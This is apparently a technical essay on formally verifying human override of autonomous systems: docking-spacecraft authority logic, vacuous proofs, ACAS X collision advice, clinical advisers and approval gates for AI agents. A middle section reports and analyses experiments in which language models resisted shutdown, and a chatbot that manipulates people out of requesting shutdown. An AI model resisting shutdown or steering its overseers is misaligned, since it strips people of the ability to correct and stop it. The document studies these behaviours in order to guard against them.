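| 1 | hold | agent | down | on | Moves to the next phase |
| 2 | approach | agent | up | off | Carries on |
| 3 and later | approach | agent | up | off | Carries on |

The agent still has authority at step 2, and the last row can repeat for ever, so even G(press → F human) fails.

The availability formula still holds for this faulty program. If someone keeps the button down, the program can ignore it on at most two steps, when hold becomes approach and when approach becomes docked. After that, the agent has no phase left to complete, and the button works. A verifier who checked only availability would therefore approve a program that can ignore the crew until the craft has docked.

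Louise Dennis describes the same kind of mistake in a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. A robot has one rule for stopping when it detects an obstacle and another for following a path when it detects a path. If the path rule wrongly has priority, the robot behaves correctly in three of the four possible situations, but when it detects both an obstacle and a path, it keeps driving instead of stopping. Dennis reports that wrong priorities for simultaneous events are typical of the errors this method of checking finds.

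Testing the button first works better than the other repair described earlier, a latch that stores a press until the program acts on it.

| Program | G(press → F human) | G(press → F≤1 human) | Longest wait for authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button first | Holds | Holds | 1 step |
| Phase completion first | Fails | Fails | No limit |
| Phase completion first, with a latch | Holds | Fails | 3 steps |

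The three-step wait occurs when both phase changes come before the takeover, so the person gains control only after the craft has docked. No real craft could complete its approach in a single step, but the model allows it because the signal can come on at any time. If the approach had to last longer, the wait would be two steps. Both this design and one that responds immediately satisfy G(press → F human).

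If the program tests the button first, it can miss the ground's "go". This is better than missing a button press, since the craft stays in hold and the ground can send another "go". A latch is still worth adding, because on a real craft a quick press may fall between two readings of the button. The latch must ignore presses made while the person already has authority. Otherwise, an old press would take authority away from the agent as soon as the person handed it back.

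### Keeping authority and knowing who has it

The docking model satisfies persistence because authority returns to the agent only when the person hands it back. The inspection robot described earlier, which resumed driving when stop signals ceased to arrive, would violate it. But the formula's value depends on how the model defines "release". If the model also counts a minute without joystick input as a release, the formula holds even for a craft that takes control back from a crew who are watching and waiting.

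A system can satisfy persistence even if its release does not work. Herrmann wants people to be able to end an intervention as easily, quickly and robustly as they start it. This requires another formula, such as G(release → F≤k agent). In the docking model, a person who wants to hand back authority during an approach must first return to hold.

Exclusive authority holds trivially in the docking model because authority is a single variable with two values, so it cannot belong to both sides at once. On a real craft, the docking computer and the manual console may each keep their own record of who is in charge. If the console updates its record first, both can briefly fire the thrusters. To find this fault, the modeller has to represent the commands that reach the thrusters, with a separate variable for each source. The formula also holds when nobody is commanding the thrusters, so a verifier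 should also check that somebody always has authority unless the crew have deliberately shut the system down.

The visibility property must rule out false reports as well as missing ones. Suppose a "manual" lamp comes on when someone presses the button, and stays on. In the run with the lost press, the lamp is lit even though the crew does not have control. This run violates the formula in the table, which compares the display with the actual authority at every step. It would satisfy a formula that required only that every change of authority appear on the display, because authority never changed.

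The override interface in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* shows the operator the robot's current action and records every intervention for later audit. Only the live display can satisfy the visibility property, because investigators use the record afterward.

### Taking over while there is still time

The formula ⟨⟨person⟩⟩G ¬collision holds in exactly the states from which a person at the controls can still avoid a collision. These states form the safe set for manual flight. Safety after override requires every takeover to happen inside this set.

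The person may press the button at any step, so the agent must never fly the craft into a state from which the person could not recover, allowing a margin for the delay k. This restricts the agent even when nobody presses the button. An autopilot that reacts faster than a human pilot could safely fly closer or faster than this rule allows. The designer then has to slow it down or give the crew an abort that the craft carries out by itself.

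The docking model has no distances or speeds, so it cannot show whether a takeover comes too late, but it can reveal a cruder danger. If the crew press the button just as the latches close, the person gains authority while the phase is still "approach", and the rules allow the person to retreat. A retreat would then fire the thrusters while the craft is attached to the station. To prevent this, the model has to record that the latches have closed and rule out a retreat until they open. Testing the button first does not prevent it, so a program can pass the obedience check and still be dangerous to take over.

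### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

The formula G(press → F≤1 human) constrains the program only when the button is down. If the model never lets anyone press the button, the formula holds whatever the rest of the program does. Verifiers call this a vacuous result. It can happen by accident, for instance if a modeller sets the button to "up" at the start and forgets to add a rule that changes it.

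*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes a simple test for formulas of this kind. The verifier replaces the part after the arrow with "false" and runs the check again. The new formula, G(press → false), can hold only if nobody ever presses the button, so if it passes, the original result was vacuous. The paper quotes IBM researchers who reported that, in their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment.

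Such a test can miss a gap that affects only one phase. If the model allows presses in hold but not during the approach, G(press → false) fails, so the original proof does not count as vacuous, but it still doesn't show that an override would work during the approach. A verifier can detect this gap by checking that a press is possible in each phase, with formulas such as EF(press ∧ approach).

Test records can also satisfy a formula vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that a recording with no request satisfies a request-and-response formula, whatever response the formula requires. The logs of a hundred automatic dockings would therefore satisfy the obedience formula because nobody tried to take over.

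Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that harnesses, the software that runs today's AI agents and checks their work, have nothing equivalent. People write those checks by hand, and a check that can never fail looks the same as one that passed.

An assumption about the environment can hide a fault without making the proof vacuous. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis describes a cruise control program whose verifiers sped up checking by assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses the brake and accelerator together. This reduced the model from 4,906 states to 1,677 and the checking time from about 32 minutes to 8. They then removed a safeguard that had let the software overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. The altered program failed the check without the assumptions but passed with them.

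A button press and a phase-complete signal rarely arrive in the same step, so a similar shortcut in the docking model would be to assume that they never do. Under that assumption, the program that checks phase completion first would pass the obedience check. The vacuity test would not flag the problem, because presses still occur at other times.

Dennis proposes checking the assumptions with a runtime monitor. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the violation and issued a warning. For a lost abort command, a warning might come too late, so including the coincidence in the model is safer.

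### Agents that influence the person's decision

The obedience formula applies only once somebody presses the button, so an agent that can influence whether anyone presses it may satisfy the formula and still defeat the purpose of the override. Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse this problem for shutdown requests in *Human Control*. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It could ignore a request to stop, but it could also steer the conversation so that the person never makes one.

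In their model, the agent first takes an action that may affect the person. The person then decides whether to request shutdown (H = 0), and the agent decides how to respond. S = 0 means that the agent has shut down, including any other agents it has created. U is the value of the outcome to the person, with zero as a neutral level, and E stands for an expected value. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

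- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person requests shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect a better outcome from shutdown than from letting the agent continue. They may also request it at other times.
- **Caution:** E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does not leave the person below the neutral level on average.

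The "do" in the first condition imposes the request on the model from outside, even in situations where the person would not have made it. A model checker does something similar by treating the button as an input that can be pressed at any step. Without the "do", an agent could meet the condition vacuously by making sure nobody ever asked it to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does not harm the person on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

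Obedience alone gives no such guarantee. In one example, an agent can manipulate a person who is equally likely to want it to shut down or to continue. The agent uses a design called utility indifference, which compensates it for any reward it would lose by shutting down, so it has no reason to disobey. It obeys every request but also manipulates the person into sometimes not making a request when they should. The person's expected outcome is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down.

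Caution rules out an agent making itself so indispensable that shutting it down would cause serious harm, in which case even a vigilant person would let it continue. A docking computer would do something similar if it approached so fast that nobody could safely take over. Safety after override is the closest of the six properties to caution. Visibility helps a person to be vigilant, but it covers only who has authority, not whether the approach is going well.

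Even an agent that always acts as the person really wants needs to be obedient, because the person's wishes may change. Carey and Everitt consider a version of the chatbot that manipulates the person and does the opposite of what they ask, but still shuts down exactly when they would prefer it to. The outcome is good until the person's wishes change and they simply want the agent to do as it is told. The expected outcome is then −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that only obedience and vigilance together protect the person against every such change of mind, provided that the change does not make the person less vigilant.

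Their conditions are hard to verify for a general-purpose agent, as they acknowledge. Vigilance and caution both depend on what the person values, and a designer who could write that down could program the agent to pursue it directly. The theorem also requires the person to be vigilant with certainty, which no real person can guarantee. Docking is an easier case because avoiding a collision captures much of what the crew value. A verifier can check a docking spacecraft's caution by proving that it stays clear of the station after an abort.

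### How much resistance should designers expect?

Carey and Everitt's work is part of a wider debate about the "shutdown problem", the task of designing capable agents that stop when asked and do not interfere with the request. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the problem's difficulty has been overstated, at least as a reason to expect an existential catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes that this shows future systems would resist even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

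Much of the evidence comes from an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, and adds that none of the tasks involved serious harm.

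*ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses unclear requests by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. The request carries a signature that the agent can verify, so the agent can tell a genuine order from text planted by an outsider. Some agents did not comply, and one reason they gave was that they put their task first. A docking craft needs the same protection, since it should obey its crew but not a stray or forged signal.

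Thorstad also challenges the mathematical arguments. One theorem, by Elliott Thornley, shows that under certain assumptions an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences will take it into account, just as Thorstad's dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This reply is reasonable for an agent with sound goals. But faults are a main reason for having an override, and the reply is less reassuring for a faulty agent, such as the one in Carey's earlier game that disregarded the order to shut down because of a programming error.

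Another objection is that preventing resistance can make agents perform worse. One proposed remedy trains agents to be neutral about how long they operate. In a simple game where agents collect coins and can press a button to play for longer, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even if the long game offers far more coins. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and argues that designers should establish how likely resistance is before accepting it.

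An override outside the agent avoids this drawback because it does not require the agent to be indifferent to anything. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues for external controls that work without the agent's cooperation. It cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command". The penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so the designer has to rank the command above every other objective. The docking program does this by testing the button before anything else, although it occasionally misses a "go" as a result.

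A proof that the override is available does not depend on whether the agent would resist, because ATL treats the agent as an opponent either way. The proof does assume that the person will choose to use the override. An agent that controls everything the crew see can keep them from seeing a reason to use it, so they need some information that does not come through the agent. The ATV's crew had such a check when Alexander Gerst measured the ship's speed with a plastic ruler.

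## Advisory agents: verifying advice that a person may refuse

An advisory agent only recommends actions, and a person's ability to refuse bad advice protects them only if they can recognise it and still have time to do something else. A pilot who hears "climb" from a collision-warning system has a few seconds to respond and may not have seen the other aircraft. An agent can also do harm by failing to give advice, for instance if a dosing program does not warn of an overdose.

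These failures suggest four properties to check:

1. The system carries out an advised action only after the person accepts that particular piece of advice. For advice number i, this is G(advice_i → (¬action_i W accept_i)).
2. The advice comes early enough to use.
3. The advice stays safe if the person follows it late, up to a stated delay.
4. Refusing the advice leaves a safe course open: G(refuse → ⟨⟨person⟩⟩G ¬harm).

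The first property concerns only the software, and a model checker can prove it on a model as small as the advisory model described earlier. The other three depend on how the situation changes while the person is thinking. The second also applies when the agent stays silent, which is safe only if a warning one step later would still come in time.

No designer can guarantee the fourth property in every situation. When two aircraft are closing fast, the advised manoeuvre may be the only one that avoids a collision, whereas refusing a drug dose usually leaves time to reconsider. The consequences of refusing determine whether it is worse for a person to accept wrong advice or to reject right advice.

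### A co-pilot that the pilot can contradict

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA-sponsored project to build an artificial co-pilot for air taxis, in which the human pilot makes the final decision. The team wrote the co-pilot in Soar, a system for programming agents as if-then rules, and tried it in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609 tiltrotor.

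The project used two scenarios. In the first, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal while the aircraft's laser and inertial sensors still work. The co-pilot reports that GPS is unreliable, and the pilot agrees or disagrees. In the second, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing. The co-pilot then proposes another landing site and gives its reasons, and the pilot accepts the site or asks for alternatives.

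The verification had two layers. For the first, the team described the pilot, the co-pilot and the sensors in AADL, a language for system architecture. They gave the pilot and the co-pilot contracts in AGREE, a tool that checks whether the components' contracts together guarantee properties of the whole system. The pilot's contract requires an answer of "agree" or "disagree" one step after every sensor warning. AGREE proved nine properties, including that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

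Another lists the only circumstances in which the aircraft may be using a sensor that the co-pilot considers unreliable: the pilot disagreed, the sensor has only just failed, or no reliable sensor was available. It therefore allows a pilot who wrongly disagrees to keep flying by a faulty GPS. Letting the pilot refuse is still useful because the co-pilot can also be wrong. It counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports roughly matches that of at least one other sensor, so it would trust two sensors with the same error over a correct one. A pilot looking out of the window might notice the error.

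The second layer checks that the co-pilot's program satisfies its contract. The team wrote a translator that turns Soar rules into input for nuXmv, a model checker, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. One formula requires that the co-pilot not choose a replacement sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees.

That formula does not quite capture the pilot's right to refuse. It uses the operator "until", which differs from W by requiring the second condition to come true eventually. The check can therefore pass only if the pilot eventually agrees on every run, which excludes a pilot who never agrees. The formula also places no condition on anything after the first agreement, so the check would miss a later change of sensor that the pilot had refused. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not exactly match the contract. Using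 W and requiring separate consent to each change would fix both problems.

The model checker also needed a description of how the aircraft behaves. Without one, its counterexamples included an aircraft at full throttle whose altitude stayed at zero, which is impossible. In another, a sensor failed and recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed the fault. That could happen on a real flight, so a description that rules it out leaves brief faults unchecked.

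The work exposed nine errors, several of which would have weakened the pilot's control. The co-pilot had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" because another program handled the answer. It also missed the pilot's choice of landing site after an abort, and it recommended replacement sensors without checking that they were reliable. The team also reports that because one variable was declared wrongly, every property that should have failed passed instead, the same kind of false success as a vacuous proof.

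The pilot's contract does not allow for a late or missing answer. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later analysed delayed pilot response as a fault, using AMASE, a tool that examines a system's properties when parts of it fail. The team also let the co-pilot learn how early each pilot likes to be warned about a doubtful sensor, and proved all its requirements again. To determine when a response comes too late, however, a verifier needs a model of how the aircraft moves.

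### How pilot delay enters a proof

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. ACAS X gives the pilot only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". When it detects no need for action, its output is "clear of conflict", and the pilot hears nothing. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

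The advice comes from a very large table. Its designers computed it by optimisation, weighing the risk of a collision against the disturbance to the pilot. The table is too big to verify directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, separately worked out the situations in which each piece of advice is safe. They proved that result and then compared the table with it.

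Suppose the advice is to climb. The weakest response that still follows it is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate, and then to hold that rate. Every other permitted response keeps the aircraft on or above this path. If the other aircraft stays far enough below the path, all permitted responses are safe, so checking this one path is enough to cover infinitely many possible flights.

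A delay of δ seconds adds a stretch at the beginning in which the pilot has not yet responded and may even be doing the opposite. In the worst case, the aircraft accelerates downwards at some rate a_d throughout the delay. From level flight, it loses ½·a_d·δ² of height and ends up descending at a_d·δ. The pilot then has to stop the descent with an upward acceleration a, which costs a further (a_d·δ)²/2a. The total loss is

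½·a_d·δ²·(1 + a_d/a).

If a_d is g/3 and a is g/4, a three-second delay uses up about 113 feet and a five-second delay about 313 feet. Both are more than the 100 feet of vertical separation that ACAS X tries to protect, so advice that is safe when followed promptly can lead to a collision when followed late.

Jeannin and colleagues proved that if every piece of advice passes the test for a given delay, no near-collision can occur, however often the advice changes. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof leaves the delay as a parameter, so the theorem holds for any value. The ACAS X design assumes that pilots respond within five seconds to most advice and within three seconds to advice that strengthens an earlier instruction.

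The absence of advice must also be checked for safety. Because ACAS X can issue new advice every second, "clear of conflict" counts as safe only if some advice would still work after one more second plus the pilot's delay. This is the exact form of the second of the four properties.

In this theorem, advice is "safe" if the pilot could follow it forever without a near-collision. The engineers building ACAS X found this too strict, because the system deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a weaker category, "safeable", for advice that is safe or that later advice can still make safe.

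### What the comparison with the real tables found

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) checked version 13 of the tables against the strict test, covering about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. With a three-second delay, 2.3% of them, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice failed the test although other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes situations in which no available advice passed, so it does not measure safety. The 2016 paper ran the strict test only on the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advice in force and also found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of that smaller total. Under the "safeable" test, the number fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

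A slower pilot can make the count of "safeable" counterexamples look better. When the pilot hardly changed course during the delay, their number fell from 266 million with no delay to 32 million with a five-second delay, while the number of situations in which no advice passed the test rose from 11.03 billion to 11.64 billion. A late response leaves fewer alternatives that would have worked, so fewer of the table's choices count as mistakes.

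In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. If both continue, they pass safely. ACAS X issues a "do not climb" advisory, the pilot levels off, and the two aircraft nearly collide about 20 seconds later. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began working to improve. They had independently found a similar case in their own simulations.

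In another counterexample, ACAS X gives no advice even though the other aircraft is 1,000 feet above, only 150 feet away horizontally, and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot begins to climb in the next second, an instruction to descend at that point comes too late. The same instruction one second earlier would have prevented the near-collision if the pilot had obeyed at once.

In a third example, from the 2016 paper, following the advice leaves ACAS X with no later advice that would keep the aircraft safely apart. The pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute when ACAS X advises continuing the descent, although advice to climb would have worked. The strongest descent it can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough to get clear.

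When engineers replayed many of the counterexamples in the full system, it often resolved the conflict with later advice, so not every counterexample is a real danger. The comparison also checked only the entries stored in the table, not the values that ACAS X calculates between them, and it assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft flying in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed the straight-line assumption. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within set limits, and proves from which positions the first pilot can always avoid a collision. The ⟨⟨person⟩⟩ notation expresses the same kind of claim. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) used the original theorem to show how a safety proof can carry over when engineers rewrite part of a model.

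### Pilots who do not follow the advice

All these proofs assume that the pilot follows the advice once the delay is over. They cover a pilot who responds late or briefly goes the wrong way, but not one who refuses. Data from TCAS, which gives the same kind of vertical advice, suggest that this leaves out many cases.

Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report a study of radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe. Pilots followed only 38% of the advisories; in 58% of cases they did not follow the advice or flew in the opposite direction. Results were much better 12 seconds after the alert, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts manoeuvres in the opposite direction at 34%. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions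 to climb or descend never rose above 30%.

The ACAS X proofs assume that pilots begin to respond within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of g. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) reports that pilots in the Boston area met this standard in 13% of cases. In 64% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they went the opposite way, some perhaps because they were flying by sight. Radar records only the aircraft's movements, so we cannot use it to tell a considered refusal from a mistake.

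The rules leave pilots little freedom to refuse. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) traces this to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS advised one crew to descend and the other to climb, but the second crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Investigators recommended that pilots always comply unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Swiss pilots must obey at once even if air traffic control has told them otherwise, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025).

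This strictness makes sense when refusing may leave no safe course, but it makes the advice almost an order. Airbus goes further with a function that helps crews follow the advice through the autopilot or the flight display. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the system is no longer purely advisory, and a pilot who disagrees has to take over instead of declining.

### Getting the person's attention

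A person cannot accept or refuse advice they have not noticed. The agents built by Archibald and colleagues display the status of each task and can also direct a person's attention. The programmer lists the situations that matter, and when the agent comes to believe that one of them has arisen, it takes on a new task, such as sending a message.

In their example, a drone on a delivery run lands and parks itself if its engine fails. The belief "parked" then triggers a task to send the drone's position to a human teammate. Model checking confirmed that whenever the drone believes it has parked, it eventually takes on this task. The property sets no deadline, and it doesn't cover whether the message arrives or anyone reads it. The drone also sends the message after landing, so the teammate learns of the decision too late to refuse it. An advisory agent would have to trigger the message earlier,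 when it first detects a possible fault.

The agent also estimates its progress as the share of steps completed in its current plan. In one illustration, it has reached the third of four steps, or 75%, when an action fails. It switches to a five-step plan, and the figure drops to 40%. A sudden drop could alert a supervisor to trouble. But the estimate only counts steps, so the supervisor can't tell from it how much time is left to intervene.

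### DAISY and the clinician's final judgement

The proofs for both the co-pilot and ACAS X include some assumption about how the person responds. A hospital adviser called DAISY is a harder case, because its safety depends on how well the person judges. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept for assessing patients in emergency departments, developed with clinicians and patients from hospitals in York and Scarborough, England. DAISY collects a patient's vital signs, personal details, symptoms and the part of the body affected. It then applies rules specified by clinicians to suggest possible diagnoses, tests, simple treatments and referrals, but the clinician makes the final judgement.

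DAISY's designers chose explicit rules so that people could examine and verify its decisions, according to the University of York's *DAISY* page. A model checker could confirm, for example, that no set of vital signs that clinicians class as an emergency leads to a routine referral. Proving that nothing happens without a clinician's acceptance should also be straightforward, but that property would hold even if the clinician accepted every suggestion without reading it.

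Research on DAISY has mostly examined staff attitudes and patient acceptance, which don't show how often a clinician would catch a wrong suggestion. *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage* collected the attitudes of health service staff in the summer of 2022. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a feasibility study with 100 patients at Scarborough General Hospital, designed to test whether patients accept being assessed by a humanoid robot. A study with 156 participants finished in March 2026, according to the registry record *DAISY*.

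Researchers could test this by giving clinicians simulated cases in which some suggestions are deliberately wrong. They should record each clinician's own assessment first, because a clinician who agrees with the system may have reached the same conclusion independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles this problem by counting only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, then measuring how often they switched to its answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

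### How often people accept wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines two errors, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials.

| | Followed the advice | Overrode the advice |
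|---|---|---|
| AI correct (75% of trials) | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| AI wrong (25% of trials) | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Participants thus rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart slightly. They responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, whereas someone who always followed the AI would have done so in 75%. Interfaces that showed more information changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they recognised errors.

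Expertise seems to help people somewhat in resisting wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions led both groups into wrong decisions. Overall, the online participants followed wrong suggestions more often than the tutors did, but the difference disappeared when the AI supplied only written reasoning.

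Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but those with access to an AI almost never did, although its advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the AI and got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. This is worrying for an adviser like DAISY, because a clinician who is unsure should order another test or ask a colleague. However, none of these experiments involved emergency clinicians, and the last used advice much worse than a hospital would tolerate.

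### Approval gates in AI agents

The approval gates in many current AI agents enforce the first of the four properties. The earlier test in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* drew approvals at random, so it showed that such a gate can work but not how well a person would use it.

With every component in place, the framework in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* intercepted 97% of unauthorised actions. Without the human interface, it intercepted 79%, because the other checks let through requests that only a person was supposed to approve. But if the people at the gate did no better than the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they would approve about six in ten of the bad requests that reached them, and the gate, working as designed, would let those through.

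An approval can also go out of date while a robot is working. For example, someone may walk into the robot's path after a supervisor has allowed it to pick up an object. In simulation, the framework's monitor detected 61% of the violations that arose after an action had started. It detected only 25% of those in which a person came too close, mainly because most of its settings did not include a check for people. An approval should therefore lapse when the conditions it was based on change, just as late advice needs to be checked again.

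Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who produced the Singapore Consensus quoted earlier, treat interruptibility and human oversight as two separate principles for managing AI agents. They also warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the supervision. If one AI summarises another's request for the person deciding whether to approve it, the quality of that decision depends on the accuracy of the summary.

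A company could test its approvers by mixing known harmful requests, with their actions disabled, into the real ones and counting how many get approved. It should also count the good requests that get rejected, and weigh the two kinds of error by the harm each does. Wrongly refusing an agent's request to delete a database causes some delay, while wrongly approving it may lose the data. With a collision warning, however, a wrong refusal can be fatal.

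## The operator in the model: awareness, reaction time and error

A person at a docking console may skip a line of the checklist, react slowly, or think they are flying when the computer still is. The operator model is the part of a formal model that represents what the person may see, know and do. It determines whether a proof covers such behavior, so the same machine can pass a check with one operator model and fail it with another. The ACAS X proofs cover pilots who respond late to an advisory but not pilots who refuse to follow it.

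### Five operator models

The docking model with 40 combinations contains a simple operator, who can do anything the controls allow at any time. An operator can instead follow a task description, which sets out the steps a person should take and when. Bolton and Bass explain in *Model Checking Human-automation Interaction with Enhanced Operator Function Model* that such descriptions cover mental as well as physical activities. A verifier can then let the operator make mistakes, such as skipping a step. Other models include the operator's beliefs about the machine, which may be wrong, or give each of the operator's actions an estimated probability.

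| Operator model | What a proof means | Size of the docking model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Free to do anything at any time | The property holds whatever the person does | 40 combinations |
| Follows a task of five steps | The property holds if the person follows the procedure | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| Follows the task but may skip one step | The property holds despite any single omission | 200 × 2 = 400 |
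| Has a belief about who is flying | The person is never wrong about who has authority | 40 × 2 = 80 |
| Acts with estimated probabilities | The risk stays below a stated figure, if the estimates are right | 40, with a probability on every transition |

The extra variables record which step the operator has reached, whether they have skipped any, and what they believe. A larger model does not always take longer to check, because an operator who follows a procedure takes only some of the possible paths. If the operator can act freely, the checker has to try every action at every step.

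A free operator makes the check stricter for some properties than for others. Obedience gets its hardest test, because the operator can press the button at the worst possible moment. The check is too strict for G ¬collision, since a free operator in manual flight can ram the station and no design would pass. It is too lenient for availability, because the formula ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F human holds if any strategy works, and a free operator can use strategies that no real person would think of.

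### A pain-relief pump that was too big to check

In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass found that even a small device can exceed what a model checker can handle. They modelled the Baxter Ipump, which gives patients pain medication within limits that medical staff program. The pump has a small screen, a key lock and eight buttons. The modelled operator could take any valid action at any time.

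They checked a formula that they wanted to fail. It stated that the pump never delivers treatment with settings that match the prescription, so a counterexample would be a sequence of actions that programs the pump correctly. On the first attempt, the model checker took more than 24 hours to translate the model into its internal form, then ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes without producing a result.

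Much of the difficulty came from the number ranges in the first model, where doses, delays and limits could each go up to 99,999. Bolton and Bass replaced decimals with whole numbers and narrowed each range to what the pump accepts. They also removed the choice of units, the security code, the alerts for an idle operator, and all but a few of the possible prescriptions. The reduced model took 5.9 hours, including 5.4 for translation, and produced the counterexample they wanted.

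However, the reduced model provides little evidence about override. Among the features Bolton and Bass removed was the real pump operator's ability to stop the initial dose by pressing the stop button twice. They had also added a handshake between operator and pump, so that the modelled person acts only when the pump is ready and does not end the action until the pump has responded. The two halves of the model needed this handshake to work together, but it rules out by assumption the kind of lost button press found in the docking model.

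A docking model that included distance, speed and propellant would have the same problem with numbers. This is a good reason to use one model to check who has authority and another to check how the craft moves.

### Life-support procedures with deliberate mistakes

VASCO, a study for the European Space Agency, modelled an operator who follows a written procedure and sometimes makes mistakes. Wortelen, Sievi and Javaux (2014), in *Verification Models for Advanced Human-Automation Interaction in Safety Critical Flight Operations*, began by collecting 38 questions about people and automation. Several concern takeovers: whether the display gives the operator enough information, while the automation is in charge, to take over quickly if it stops; whether the handover happens gradually; and whether operators regularly practise by hand what the automation normally does.

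The method has seven steps. The team identifies the human problems that matter, breaks the system into people, machines, tasks and displays, and selects the relevant questions. It then finds or builds a model of each part, chooses a verification technique, runs the checks, and turns the results into design changes.

The team tried this on the air circulation system of Columbus, Europe's laboratory on the ISS, using software to insert human errors into the flight procedures. One display made operators unusually likely to pick the wrong item. The procedure required operators to verify the result, but the same confusion affected the verification, so they would probably miss the error. The team proposed splitting the display in two.

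They also compared two layouts for a task in which the operator switches off the monitoring of several sensor values. The operator either verifies each command immediately or gives all the commands and then verifies them together. They found that immediate verification was more likely to leave a skipped step undetected, presumably because someone who skips a command also skips the check attached to it. The same could happen in a takeover. A cosmonaut who skips the line "press the button" may also skip "check the manual lamp" if it comes straight after, but a separate check before the first joystick input would catch the omission.

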